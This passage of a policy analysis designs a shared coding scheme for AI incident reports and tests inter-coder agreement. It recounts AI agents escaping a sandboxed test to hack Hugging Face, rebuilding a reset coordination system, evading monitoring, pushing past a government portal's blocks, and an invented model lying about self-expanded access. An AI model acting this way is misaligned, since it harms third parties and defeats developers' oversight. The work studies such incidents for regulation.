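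The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information. Of these, 48 are essential in at least one of the initial, intermediate and final reports, and the other 39 are optional in all three. An authority can adopt all or part of the format. It can also rename items to suit local usage and stay aligned with FIRE, as long as the concepts remain equivalent.

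BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) does not set common reporting thresholds or deadlines, but it has a field for what triggered the report. The legal-ground field in the common record serves the same purpose.

The FSB's format took 18 months to design. Its working group expected more than 80% of the items to need little or moderate effort and put the rest through several rounds of workshops with authorities and companies. The group also compared the format with existing national and regional forms. FSB (2025) reports a robustness test on industry data with sensitive details removed. After a consultation that drew 16 responses, the final format had fewer items than the FSB had proposed, according to FSB's *Summary of document history* (2025). Designers of an AI form are likely to face similar pressure to cut items.

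GFMA (2024), a trade association for financial markets, warned that if only some jurisdictions adopt FIRE, companies might build extra processes for those jurisdictions while keeping the old ones for the rest. The FSB responds that FIRE can be useful even if no jurisdiction adopts it, because companies can map all their reporting duties to one format. It plans to review how this has worked at a workshop in 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether FIRE saves time.

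The argument for a common format is strongest when there are many reporting channels. With four channels, a separate crosswalk for every pair would take six tables, while mapping each channel to a common format takes four. With ten channels, the numbers are 45 and 10.

### Three designs for the common record

The simplest design keeps only what every form asks for, the **lowest common denominator**. For the European, Californian and New York forms, that means a date and a description. Coders would have to infer almost nothing, every record would be complete, and developers would have no new questions to answer. The design would suit a monthly count of reports but almost nothing else, since nobody could group the incidents by harm or see why the law required the report. Adding new laws could also shrink the set of shared fields but never expand it.

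The opposite design, the **union of all fields**, discards nothing, so nobody has to guess today which fact will matter in five years. The nine European points and the four state items overlap roughly in the date and the account of events, which leaves 11 separate items. But a Californian report would have "not asked" in 7 of them. Each new form would add more fields, including near-duplicates such as another kind of date, and keeping them all separate would do less to translate the reports into shared categories.

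A **small core with extensions** follows FIRE's example. The core contains the fields analysts need for every incident, and each extension applies to one kind of report.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Core | Event number; report number; regime and legal ground; filing date; date of the incident; description and source text; harm that occurred; harm that could have followed; system behaviour |
| Frontier developers | Model and version; development stage; internal use; contributing factors; failed safeguards |
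| Critical infrastructure | Sector; length of the disruption; whether it was reversible |
| Fundamental rights | Right affected; group affected |

This design seems best for AI incidents because it allows comparisons across all the regimes without discarding information that only one of them collects. The coverage table helps in choosing the core fields. A field that describes the incident should be in the core only if a coder can fill it from every form, either directly or by inference. Usage rights fail this test for every form, and actions taken fail it for both states' forms.

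The core must also stay much smaller than FIRE's, which has 48 essential items, 12 times as many as California requires. Banks fill in FIRE's items themselves, but a coder would have to extract the answers for the AI record from a report already filed.

The main risk is that difficult questions are put in the extensions and never moved to the core. Companies may prefer an optional field on failed safeguards to a compulsory one, and authorities that want a quick agreement may accept this. Analysts would then have complete data on dates and very little on why controls failed. A written rule for moving fields into the core would reduce this risk. Internal use is the obvious first field to move, since two of the three forms already include a question about it and the Commission could add one to its template.

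## Five incidents recoded under three laws

Three of the cases below happened in 2026. The other two are hypothetical and cover California's deception ground and the EU's fundamental-rights ground, which the real cases do not clearly meet. Authorities keep the reports they receive confidential, so the coding relies on public accounts. The codes are original analysis except where credited to the OECD, and a coder with the actual filings might change some of them.

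### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 test that led to this break-in involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped and took the test answers from Hugging Face's systems.

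Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it without knowing whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The known harm was limited. Aptible's *Agentic AI security* quotes Hugging Face's finding that the attack affected no other customer-facing content. The models read no customer records except operational data about search queries. They also got into a customer's account at a second company, Modal Labs.

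The common record would include the incident as a chain of events.

| When | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | Models | Separate copies shared results through an internal OpenAI system |
| Before the break-in | OpenAI, then a model | Staff reset the system, but a running model rebuilt the arrangement within two days |
| Early July | Models | They left the test environment and reached the internet |
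| 11 to 13 July | Models | They entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It said that its models were responsible |

The first two rows come from Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which summarises a conference talk that OpenAI staff gave in August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the incident to 11 July, a date its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account. The models had escaped OpenAI's control by then. Küsters adds that OpenAI's monitoring missed the coordination between the models, and that staff discovered it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. A record with only the July date would make it seem that the loss of control started when the harm did.

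### Why California did not require a report

Pho and GovAI both note that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. The break-in injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the reporting ground for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena checked each of that ground's conditions.

| Condition | Assessment by Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Possible, but public accounts do not show whether the models tried to hide what they did |
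| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, because the costs were limited and nobody was injured |

Later evidence makes the first condition look weaker. In Küsters' summary of the August talk, detection was a bigger problem than concealment. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently described their actions as illegitimate, but OpenAI had no practical way to find those passages among millions of others.

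Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only from an investigation. A developer may need weeks to find out whether its model deceived anyone, and the authority will not hear about the event in the meantime. This objection seems right, especially for the third condition, because a regulator would want to check a judgement about catastrophic risk for itself.

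On the same reading, the break-in would not be reportable in Illinois or, from January 2027, in New York, because both states use the same definition. New York officials could still interpret it differently, because California's view does not bind them.

### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Commentators disagree about whether it had to, partly because the AI Act may not cover a model in an internal test, and partly because the break-in may not count as a serious incident.

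Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

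One reply comes from the DIGITAL SME Alliance, which points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test, with its filters off, was not the one it sells. The other reply is that the exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The test arguably became a real-world one when the models attacked a real company, but "real-world testing" more naturally means a planned trial. Oddly, that reading would give a developer that carefully arranges a trial outside the laboratory more duties than one whose models break out by accident.

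Even if the Act covers the test, the break-in must still meet the definition of a serious incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that it arguably does not, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Of the four, harm to property comes closest to being met. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which interprets the same definition, considers how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, which strengthens the case for reporting, but there is no sign of lasting damage.

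However, Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a deadline for reporting them. It is fairly clear from these documents that the Commission expects a report. But the guidance isn't binding. The Commission can use it to interpret the four harms in the Act, for example by treating a compromised server as damaged property, but not to add a fifth. Herbosch nevertheless concludes that the break-in was reportable.

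The objection about harm seems harder to answer than the one about testing, because at least one of the models was on the European market but none of the four harms clearly fits. It is doubtful that the text alone creates a duty to report.

OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle whether the event met the reporting threshold, because a company may have good reasons to report an event that falls below it. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses this in the case of the German-language website that OpenAI's agents used as a forum. OpenAI had just said that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

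Press coverage does not even establish whether OpenAI had filed one report or two in Europe by mid-September. Hennis and The Next Web say the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German-language website, while Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it.

The AI Office has since requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies over agents that hacked outside organisations.

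### Coding the break-in

The relation is "direct cause", the stage is "evaluation", and the severity is "incident". The legal-ground field should contain "Article 55, ground not public", with a note that the duty to report is disputed.

Harm type is less obvious, and the OECD's monitor is inconsistent about it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists economic or property harm and reputational harm. However, its AI-generated explanation classes the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which the entry does not list as a harm type. A second entry for the same break-in, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds human or fundamental rights without naming any right. The public accounts support economic or property harm and reputational harm, so a coder should record only those two.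 Entering "critical infrastructure" would also wrongly suggest that the event met the EU's ground (b).

The mechanism is coded as "loss of control" and marked as known. OpenAI has not alleged that its models deceived it, so any suspicion of deception belongs in the coder's own assessment. The AI Incident Database also lists a New York Times article about the agents' attempts to trick an outside company's robot detector. Those attempts targeted an outsider, so they don't fit the code "deception of the developer" or the corresponding ground in Californian law.

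The field for the basis of the cause code is hard to fill in here. OpenAI published its own technical report and also allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. GovAI says such voluntary investigations had a limited scope and left important questions open. "Independent investigation" would suggest something closer to an air-accident inquiry, so "developer's account" is the safer entry, with a note about METR's work.

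### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The portal had repeatedly blocked it. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

The portal contains non-sensitive statistics, including spending data (Telecompaper, *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*). Prime minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

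Much of the criticism concerned timing. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. It could have done so in a first report with "pending" in the fields for cause and harm.

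No authority appears to have said publicly whether any of the three laws required a report. On the state laws, Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. That fits this case, which involved no injury and no known deception of OpenAI. Under the EU Act, a duty to report seems even more doubtful than in the Hugging Face incident, because the agent ran on a research model and the files were not sensitive. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not require the harm to happen in Europe, so the location of the harm does not rule out a duty to report.

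The relation is again "direct cause" and the severity is "incident". To match the Hugging Face coding, the harm type should be "economic or property", marked only as "potential" because the public accounts mention unauthorised access and an investigation but no damage. A stricter coder could reasonably enter "none reported".

The code list has no suitable code for the stage of this incident. OpenAI had presumably not released the "research model", but it could have been in training, under evaluation or in internal use. Entering "unknown" would discard what the coder knows, so the list needs another code, "before release, exact stage unknown".

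The mechanism is uncertain too. The agent got past limits set by the Australian government, but whether it also broke limits set by OpenAI depends on its instructions, which are not public. Coders should therefore mark "loss of control" as potential.

### The visa applications

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model in a test had submitted forms to a live US government website. Hoefer reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department site and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

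None of the three laws seems to have required this. The applications caused none of the EU's four harms, and nothing public suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. Fischer and Presta's general remark about breakouts supports the same conclusion for California and New York, but no official appears to have addressed the case under any of these laws.

The severity is "hazard" because no harm followed. The incident could have harmed the public interest, for example if false applications had delayed real ones. The stage is "evaluation".

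Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a control incident under the new federal guidance because the model acted without instruction and outside the limits of its task. "Loss of control" is therefore a defensible code, even though the model may only have been trying to finish the job.

The public account does not date the 20 submissions individually, so one record with 20 in the quantity field is more accurate than 20 records with guessed dates. Submissions with known dates could each have their own record, linked by a cluster number.

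### Two invented cases

**A model that deceives its developer.** In this invented case, a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its internal software. For a week in 2027, the model extends its own access to the servers that hold its weights while falsely reporting that it has stayed within its permissions. An engineer notices and removes the access before anyone is harmed.

The event is not a serious incident in the EU because it caused none of the four harms. Hennis points out that near misses appear in three measures of the Code of Practice but nowhere in the Act. A signatory might therefore have to consider this event when it reassesses its safety framework, without having to file a report.

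In California, and in New York from January 2027, the developer must report the deception only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Here it probably does, because the model was gaining the means to evade control. If the model had lied about finishing tedious software checks, the developer could reasonably decide that the risk had not changed. Both versions get the mechanism code "deception of the developer" and the stage "internal use", but the severity is "serious hazard" in the first and "hazard" in the second.

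**A hiring system that breaches fundamental rights.** In another invented case, a German retailer buys a recruitment program trained on past hiring decisions. The program first went on sale in January 2028, after the EU's rules for such systems had started to apply. An audit finds that it ranked 60 women below men with the same qualifications.

The provider must report this in the EU under ground (c), on fundamental rights. If no court has found an infringement yet, the provider might dispute that one has occurred. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. California and New York would not require a report.

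The relation is "failure to comply with legal frameworks". The harm type is "human or fundamental rights", the stage is "general release", and the mechanism is "other wrong output". The OECD severity is "incident", unless the coder judges the violation to be serious.

### The pooled table

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms | Deception (invented) | Hiring (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
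| Reportable in the EU | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| Reportable in California | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | Only if catastrophic risk materially increased | No |
| Reportable in New York from 2027 | No, on California's reading | Apparently not | Apparently not | As in California | No |
| Who said so | California officials; commentators on the EU | Fischer and Presta on the states, in general terms | Fischer and Presta on the states, in general terms | Text of the laws | Text of the laws |
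| Relation | Direct cause | Direct cause | Direct cause | Direct cause | Failure to comply with legal frameworks |
| Severity | Incident | Incident | Hazard | Hazard or serious hazard | Incident |
| Harm that occurred | Economic or property; reputational | Economic or property (potential) | None reported | None reported | Human or fundamental rights |
| Stage | Evaluation | Before release, exact stage unknown | Evaluation | Internal use | General release |
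| Mechanism | Loss of control | Loss of control (potential) | Loss of control | Deception of the developer | Other wrong output |

By harm type, the five cases look like a mixed set of mostly minor problems. Two involve economic or property harm, one of them along with reputational harm, and a third involves fundamental rights. The other two caused no reported harm, so an analyst who counted only harmful events would leave them out. A policymaker using this count might prioritize network security and compensation for victims.

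By mechanism, however, three of the five cases are losses of control, and a fourth is a model that deceived its developer. In all three real cases, the agent exceeded its limits to complete an authorised task. This suggests working on how developers confine and monitor agents, including those that have not yet hurt anybody.

The mechanism count depends on what "loss of control" means, however, so coders need to define the term before they count. If it requires that the developer tried to stop the model and failed, the count would fall from three to one. Only the Hugging Face incident clearly qualifies, because a model rebuilt the shared system after OpenAI had reset it.

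The proportions also don't measure how common each failure is. Two cases are invented, and the real ones are well known because they became public. Fischer and Presta mention other incidents, including a test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

### Which conclusions depend on the thresholds

The next table shows what each authority would have if it received only the reports its law requires. The broad reading of EU law assumes that the Act covers unreleased models and treats any unauthorised entry into a computer system as a serious incident. The narrow reading includes neither break-in. The state rows use the definition that California and New York share.

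| Collection | Cases | Harm that occurred | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 5 | Economic or property 2; reputational 1; rights 1; none 2 | Loss of control 3; deception 1; other wrong output 1 |
| EU, broad reading | 3 | Economic or property 2; reputational 1; rights 1 | Loss of control 2; other wrong output 1 |
| EU, narrow reading | 1 | Rights 1 | Other wrong output 1 |
| California or New York, if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk | 1 | None 1 | Deception 1 |
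| California or New York, if it did not | 0 | No cases | No cases |

The harm codes add up to more than the number of cases in two rows because Hugging Face has two.

The differences between the collections come from the laws' thresholds, since the five events are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the state collection might conclude that models deceive their developers but never escape from tests, while someone who saw only the European collection, under the narrow reading, might conclude that AI systems discriminate but don't break into computers. The thresholds also make rights violations seem to happen only in Europe, because a Californian employer could use the same hiring program with the same result and have nothing to report under SB 53.

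Some findings stay the same whichever law's threshold is applied. None of the five cases involved a death or physical injury. The three real cases also resemble each other in what the agents did, but an analyst can see this only in a collection that includes events below the thresholds.

OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation could substantially change California's figures. Constantin reports that the proposal covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks the request could also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors. If developers had to report such conduct, the Hugging Face case would probably qualify. The Medicare case might too, depending on the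 model's stage and on whether the non-public files count as confidential. California's total for these five cases could then rise from zero or one to two or three, and most of its reports would concern loss of control instead of deception. The visa applications would still not be included, because the model used a public form and did not get past any security controls.

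## Checking that coders agree and keeping the categories current

Of the five cases above, three count as loss of control under one definition and only one under a stricter one. If two coders use different definitions, the totals will depend on who coded which report. Whoever builds the common record should therefore check that several coders apply the categories the same way before publishing any figures, and check again whenever the categories change.

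### How to test a scheme

Two coders separately code the same reports, using the same written definitions. Somebody then compares their answers one field at a time. Suppose they code the severity of 50 reports as either "incident" or "hazard".

| | Second coder: incident | Second coder: hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: incident | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: hazard | 5 | 15 | 20 |
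| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The coders agree on 35 reports, or 70%, but they would have agreed on some of these by luck. The first coder chose "incident" for 60% of the reports and the second for 50%. If both had assigned their codes at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "incident" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the reports and "hazard" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining 50% the coders achieved:

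κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". The cut-offs are arbitrary, but 0.4 is too low for a field that separates harm from near misses.

The 15 disagreements are more useful than the score. In 10 of them only the first coder chose "incident", which suggests this coder needs less evidence of harm. The Medicare portal case, with unauthorised access but no reported damage, could easily cause such a split. A new sentence in the definition could settle it, such as "Unauthorised access counts as harm only if the report mentions damage, cost or exposed personal data." The coders should test the new wording on reports they haven't seen, since they have already discussed the old ones.

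Rewriting definitions usually improves agreement between coders, but not always. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers coded errors behind deaths after surgery, refined their tool and then coded 430 more cases. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose for five of the six variables measured but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for situational awareness. Each field therefore needs its own score, because an average would have hidden that decline.

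### Small samples and rare codes

AI authorities have so few reports that they may be tempted to test a scheme on ten. Suppose the coders agree on seven of them, in the same proportions as before, so that kappa is again 0.4. Its approximate standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Reports coded | Approximate 95% interval around a kappa of 0.4 |
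|---|---|
| 10 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.27 to 0.53 |

The formula is rough for such a small sample, but ten reports are clearly too few to distinguish coders who are guessing from coders who agree almost perfectly. If the two coders had agreed on one more report, kappa could have been 0.58. Authorities can enlarge the sample by rewriting public incidents in the format of a legal report, although real reports may be harder to code.

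Another problem is that coders can agree on most reports yet seldom agree on where a rare code applies. Suppose two coders check 50 reports for deception. Both mark one report, the first coder alone marks three, the second alone marks two, and neither marks the other 44. They agree on 90% of the reports, but on only one of the six that either coder marked. Kappa is only 0.23, because nearly all of their agreement is on reports that clearly involved no deception.

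Rare codes lower some agreement statistics more than others. In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, three people coded 110 transcripts from aircraft flight decks. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, and 0.87 on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare codes. Authorities should choose the statistic before the test and publish the result with the table of agreements and disagreements.

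### Agreement among drug-safety coders

Regulators have required MedDRA codes for decades, but the systematic review *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, by Schroll and colleagues, searched three databases in 2011 and 2012 and found only one test of whether coders agree on them. In that test, two experienced coders who were using MedDRA for the first time separately coded 260 adverse events from a trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 of the events, or 12%. They disagreed on only about 5% higher up the hierarchy, so many of the mismatched terms were at least related.

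A medical committee also checked the codes. It judged 8% of the codes inaccurate for events that the coders had considered easy. Two coders can agree and both be wrong, so an agreement test also needs an expert to check some of the codes they agreed on.

Strict rules can make coders agree on codes that miss what a report means. Schroll and colleagues point out that coders following MedDRA's coding guide record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report clearly states that the purpose was suicide. These coders will agree with each other, but suicide attempts become harder to find. Similarly, in the common record, a coder enters "deception of the developer" only if the developer alleges it. That rule is still worth having, but anyone searching for deception should also search the coders' own assessments.

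### Agreement on the human causes of accidents

Causes are harder to code than symptoms. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for aviation, sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, from a pilot's unsafe acts up to the influence of the organisation.

Olsen's *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) tested the system in military air traffic control. Air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, read 14 incident reports and coded the findings. Agreement on the 19 categories was about 35% in both groups, so expertise in human factors did not help. In an earlier trial by Olsen and Shorrock, four controllers recoded five reports after 4 to 20 months and chose the same categories as before less than half the time.

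In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) found the system reliable, contrary to Olsen, after asking 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causes of real accidents. However, these participants had just finished a two-day workshop, each cause was a single statement, and the researchers had rewritten statements that confused people in a pilot. The study shows what trained coders can do with clear material, whereas Olsen's test is closer to an office coding ordinary reports. AI authorities should expect results nearer to Olsen's unless they pay for training.

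The disagreement extends to the literature as a whole. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that five of the six papers that specifically examined agreement between coders had found the system unreliable. Burnham argued that some overall scores looked good only because coders agreed on which codes obviously did not apply. The Air Force had stopped using the military version of HFACS to code its less serious ground accidents in October 2015.

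Shappell replied that the problem was 147 finer codes the military had added, and that the Air Force should have cut those instead of abandoning the framework. Both have a point. The deception example shows that obvious negatives can inflate agreement, and finer codes do produce lower agreement. But Olsen found low agreement on the original 19 categories, so the added codes cannot be the whole explanation.

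The table compares coarse and fine codes in four systems. The military figures come from a test in which O'Connor had 123 students at a US Navy aviation safety school code two accident scenarios. The last row comes from *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, in which two researchers practised together on 20 hospital investigations and then separately coded 40 others.

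| System | Coarser codes | Finer codes |
|---|---|---|
| MedDRA | About 95% | 88% |
| HFACS, controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
| HFACS, human-factors specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |
| Military HFACS | 53% to 99% | 24% to 43% |
| Hospital incidents (kappa) | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Percentage agreement is always at least as high for coarse codes as for fine ones, because coders who choose the same fine code also share the coarse code above it. The size of the drop from coarse to fine limits how far to follow the earlier advice to store each report at the finest level its contents support, since a fine code that two coders assign differently adds noise. For now, causes should probably be coded no more finely than the three broad contributing factors in the common record.

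In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips gave 22 military officers information from an interview about an aviation incident and asked them to code it using the system, which the US military had been using since 2005. O'Connor and colleagues recommend testing a coding system before it is widely adopted.

The coders in such a test should come from the authorities that will use the common record. *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (2010) offers a model. In that study, seven coders from different European countries classified the causes of the same four road accidents. Californian and European officials who code the same reports might find that "serious" ordinarily means something different in each office.

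### Agreement on AI incidents

Published agreement scores for AI taxonomies are high, but the tests are small. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of 156 service failures, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. In a later check of 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The rulebook had only four categories of technical cause, such as infrastructure failures, and engineers presumably had good records of each failure.

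*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 between its author and one other engineer on 20 incidents. The result is encouraging, especially since the engineer had independently marked some cases as ambiguous. But two coders who disagree on one report in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

The editors of the AI Incident Database have much longer experience and are less optimistic. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced but did not eliminate the variation between people applying CSET's harm taxonomy. They attribute part of the remaining variation to the coders' different cultural and personal experiences. It is often unclear whether an intangible harm happened or only could have.

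Coders also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. One coder could record a single incident lasting years, while another could record a separate incident for each family. The exact start date is also unknown, because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

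How coders sort reports into events can change a total far more than a disputed harm code. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. An agreement test for the common record should therefore begin by having each coder sort the reports into events.

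### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of reports in a day, so researchers have started to compare models' codes with people's. The tool that Mylius built for the AI Incident Database uses a Claude model, which first summarises an incident and assigns its categories. The model then rates the severity of the harm from the structured facts alone, because commentary in the original news reports had led to errors. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and much further off for a few. Mylius therefore advises treating trends in the data as illustrative.

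Other validations have had mixed results. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code what companies and others did to repair the harm from AI incidents. On a sample of 200, its labels matched human labels 87% of the time for the type of action and 79% for who was responsible.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) shows how much the prompt matters when a model codes incidents. The model had to identify which work tasks were involved in each incident. Its kappa with two researchers' agreed answers was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between the two researchers. After they refined the prompt, the model's kappa rose to 0.97. But they measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents rather than new ones, so the new prompt may partly fit the peculiarities of that sample.

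Mengesha and colleagues more usefully compared a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Three people and a small Claude model judged whether incidents involved injury or damage from self-driving vehicles. Average kappa was 0.69 between the model and the people, and 0.56 among the people. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, which four people judged, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68.

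The model did worse on parts of the task. When it decided only whether the harmful event had occurred in the vehicle cases, its kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because they ran one model once and had few raters. They also suspect that one person may have seen the model's answers. The study suggests that a model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but not that it can replace them.

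Lambros and Wilson (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, using three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 of the incidents before seeing the models' votes. *Precision*, the share of incidents placed in a category that belonged there, ranged from 93% for two categories to 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that AI systems search, so an unchecked count of that last category would have consisted mostly of incidents that didn't belong in it.

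Better models may not solve this. Lambros and Wilson tried four frontier models, and none beat the baseline's balanced accuracy of 0.863. Some errors come from categories that overlap in practice. Precision was only 31% for the category of exposing a system's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose them to manipulate the system, which is a separate category. A field that accepts several answers, like the one for system behaviour, lets coders record both.

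Their method also reproduced only 26% of the labels on 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected. The sample is small, but agents caused all three real cases in the previous section, so authorities most need good coding for this kind of report.

Stable category shares don't prove that the coding is accurate either. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used a model to code responses to AI incidents and found that changing the prompt moved each category's share of the labels by only 1% to 3%. But two prompts can produce the same shares while assigning different codes to individual reports, if the differences cancel out.

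A model is most useful as a second coder for the common record. A person codes each report first, the model codes it separately, and a colleague reviews every field where the two codings differ. The model's version and prompt should be stored with its codes, because a change to either could change the results.

### When the filer's own model codes the report

If Anthropic reports that a Claude model deceived its engineers and the authority uses Claude to code the report, the coding could be biased in Anthropic's favour, even if nobody intended it. Claude might also share the flaw that caused the incident and fail to flag the behaviour as unusual. None of the validations above appears to have tested for either problem, so the size of either effect is unknown.

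The company would have an advantage even if its model coded fairly. Before filing, it could run draft reports through the model and reword them until the model coded "deception of the developer" as "other wrong output". Any company can try this with a competitor's public model, but only the developer can also change the model.

To test whether a model favours its developer, the authority can give it 50 of the developer's reports twice, once with the developer's name and once with a competitor's, and compare the codes. If the codes are milder under the developer's name, the model should not code that developer's reports. The test can miss favouritism if the model recognises the developer's products from the description, so it is safer never to use a model to code its developer's reports.

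Lambros and Wilson had models from three companies vote, which limits the influence of any one model. All three have downloadable weights, so an authority could run them on its own computers and avoid sending confidential reports to one of the filer's competitors. Whichever model the authority uses, a person should decide any code that affects whether the event was reportable.

### Who should do the coding

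The company that files a report knows most about the incident but also has the most to lose from an unfavourable code. Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, in which the drug was first reported to be generally well tolerated. The drug group had an unusual number of cases of "emotional lability". The FDA and independent experts found that this term had been used only for patients with suicidal tendencies. Other such cases had been coded as "aggression" or "exacerbation of depression". Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was deliberate. Readers of the published tables could not have discovered it because they saw only the codes.

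The receiving authority has less reason to soften the codes and can ask the company questions. However, each authority will develop its own coding habits, as national aviation authorities did. A central team would be more consistent and see more cases, but it may have no legal right to read the reports.

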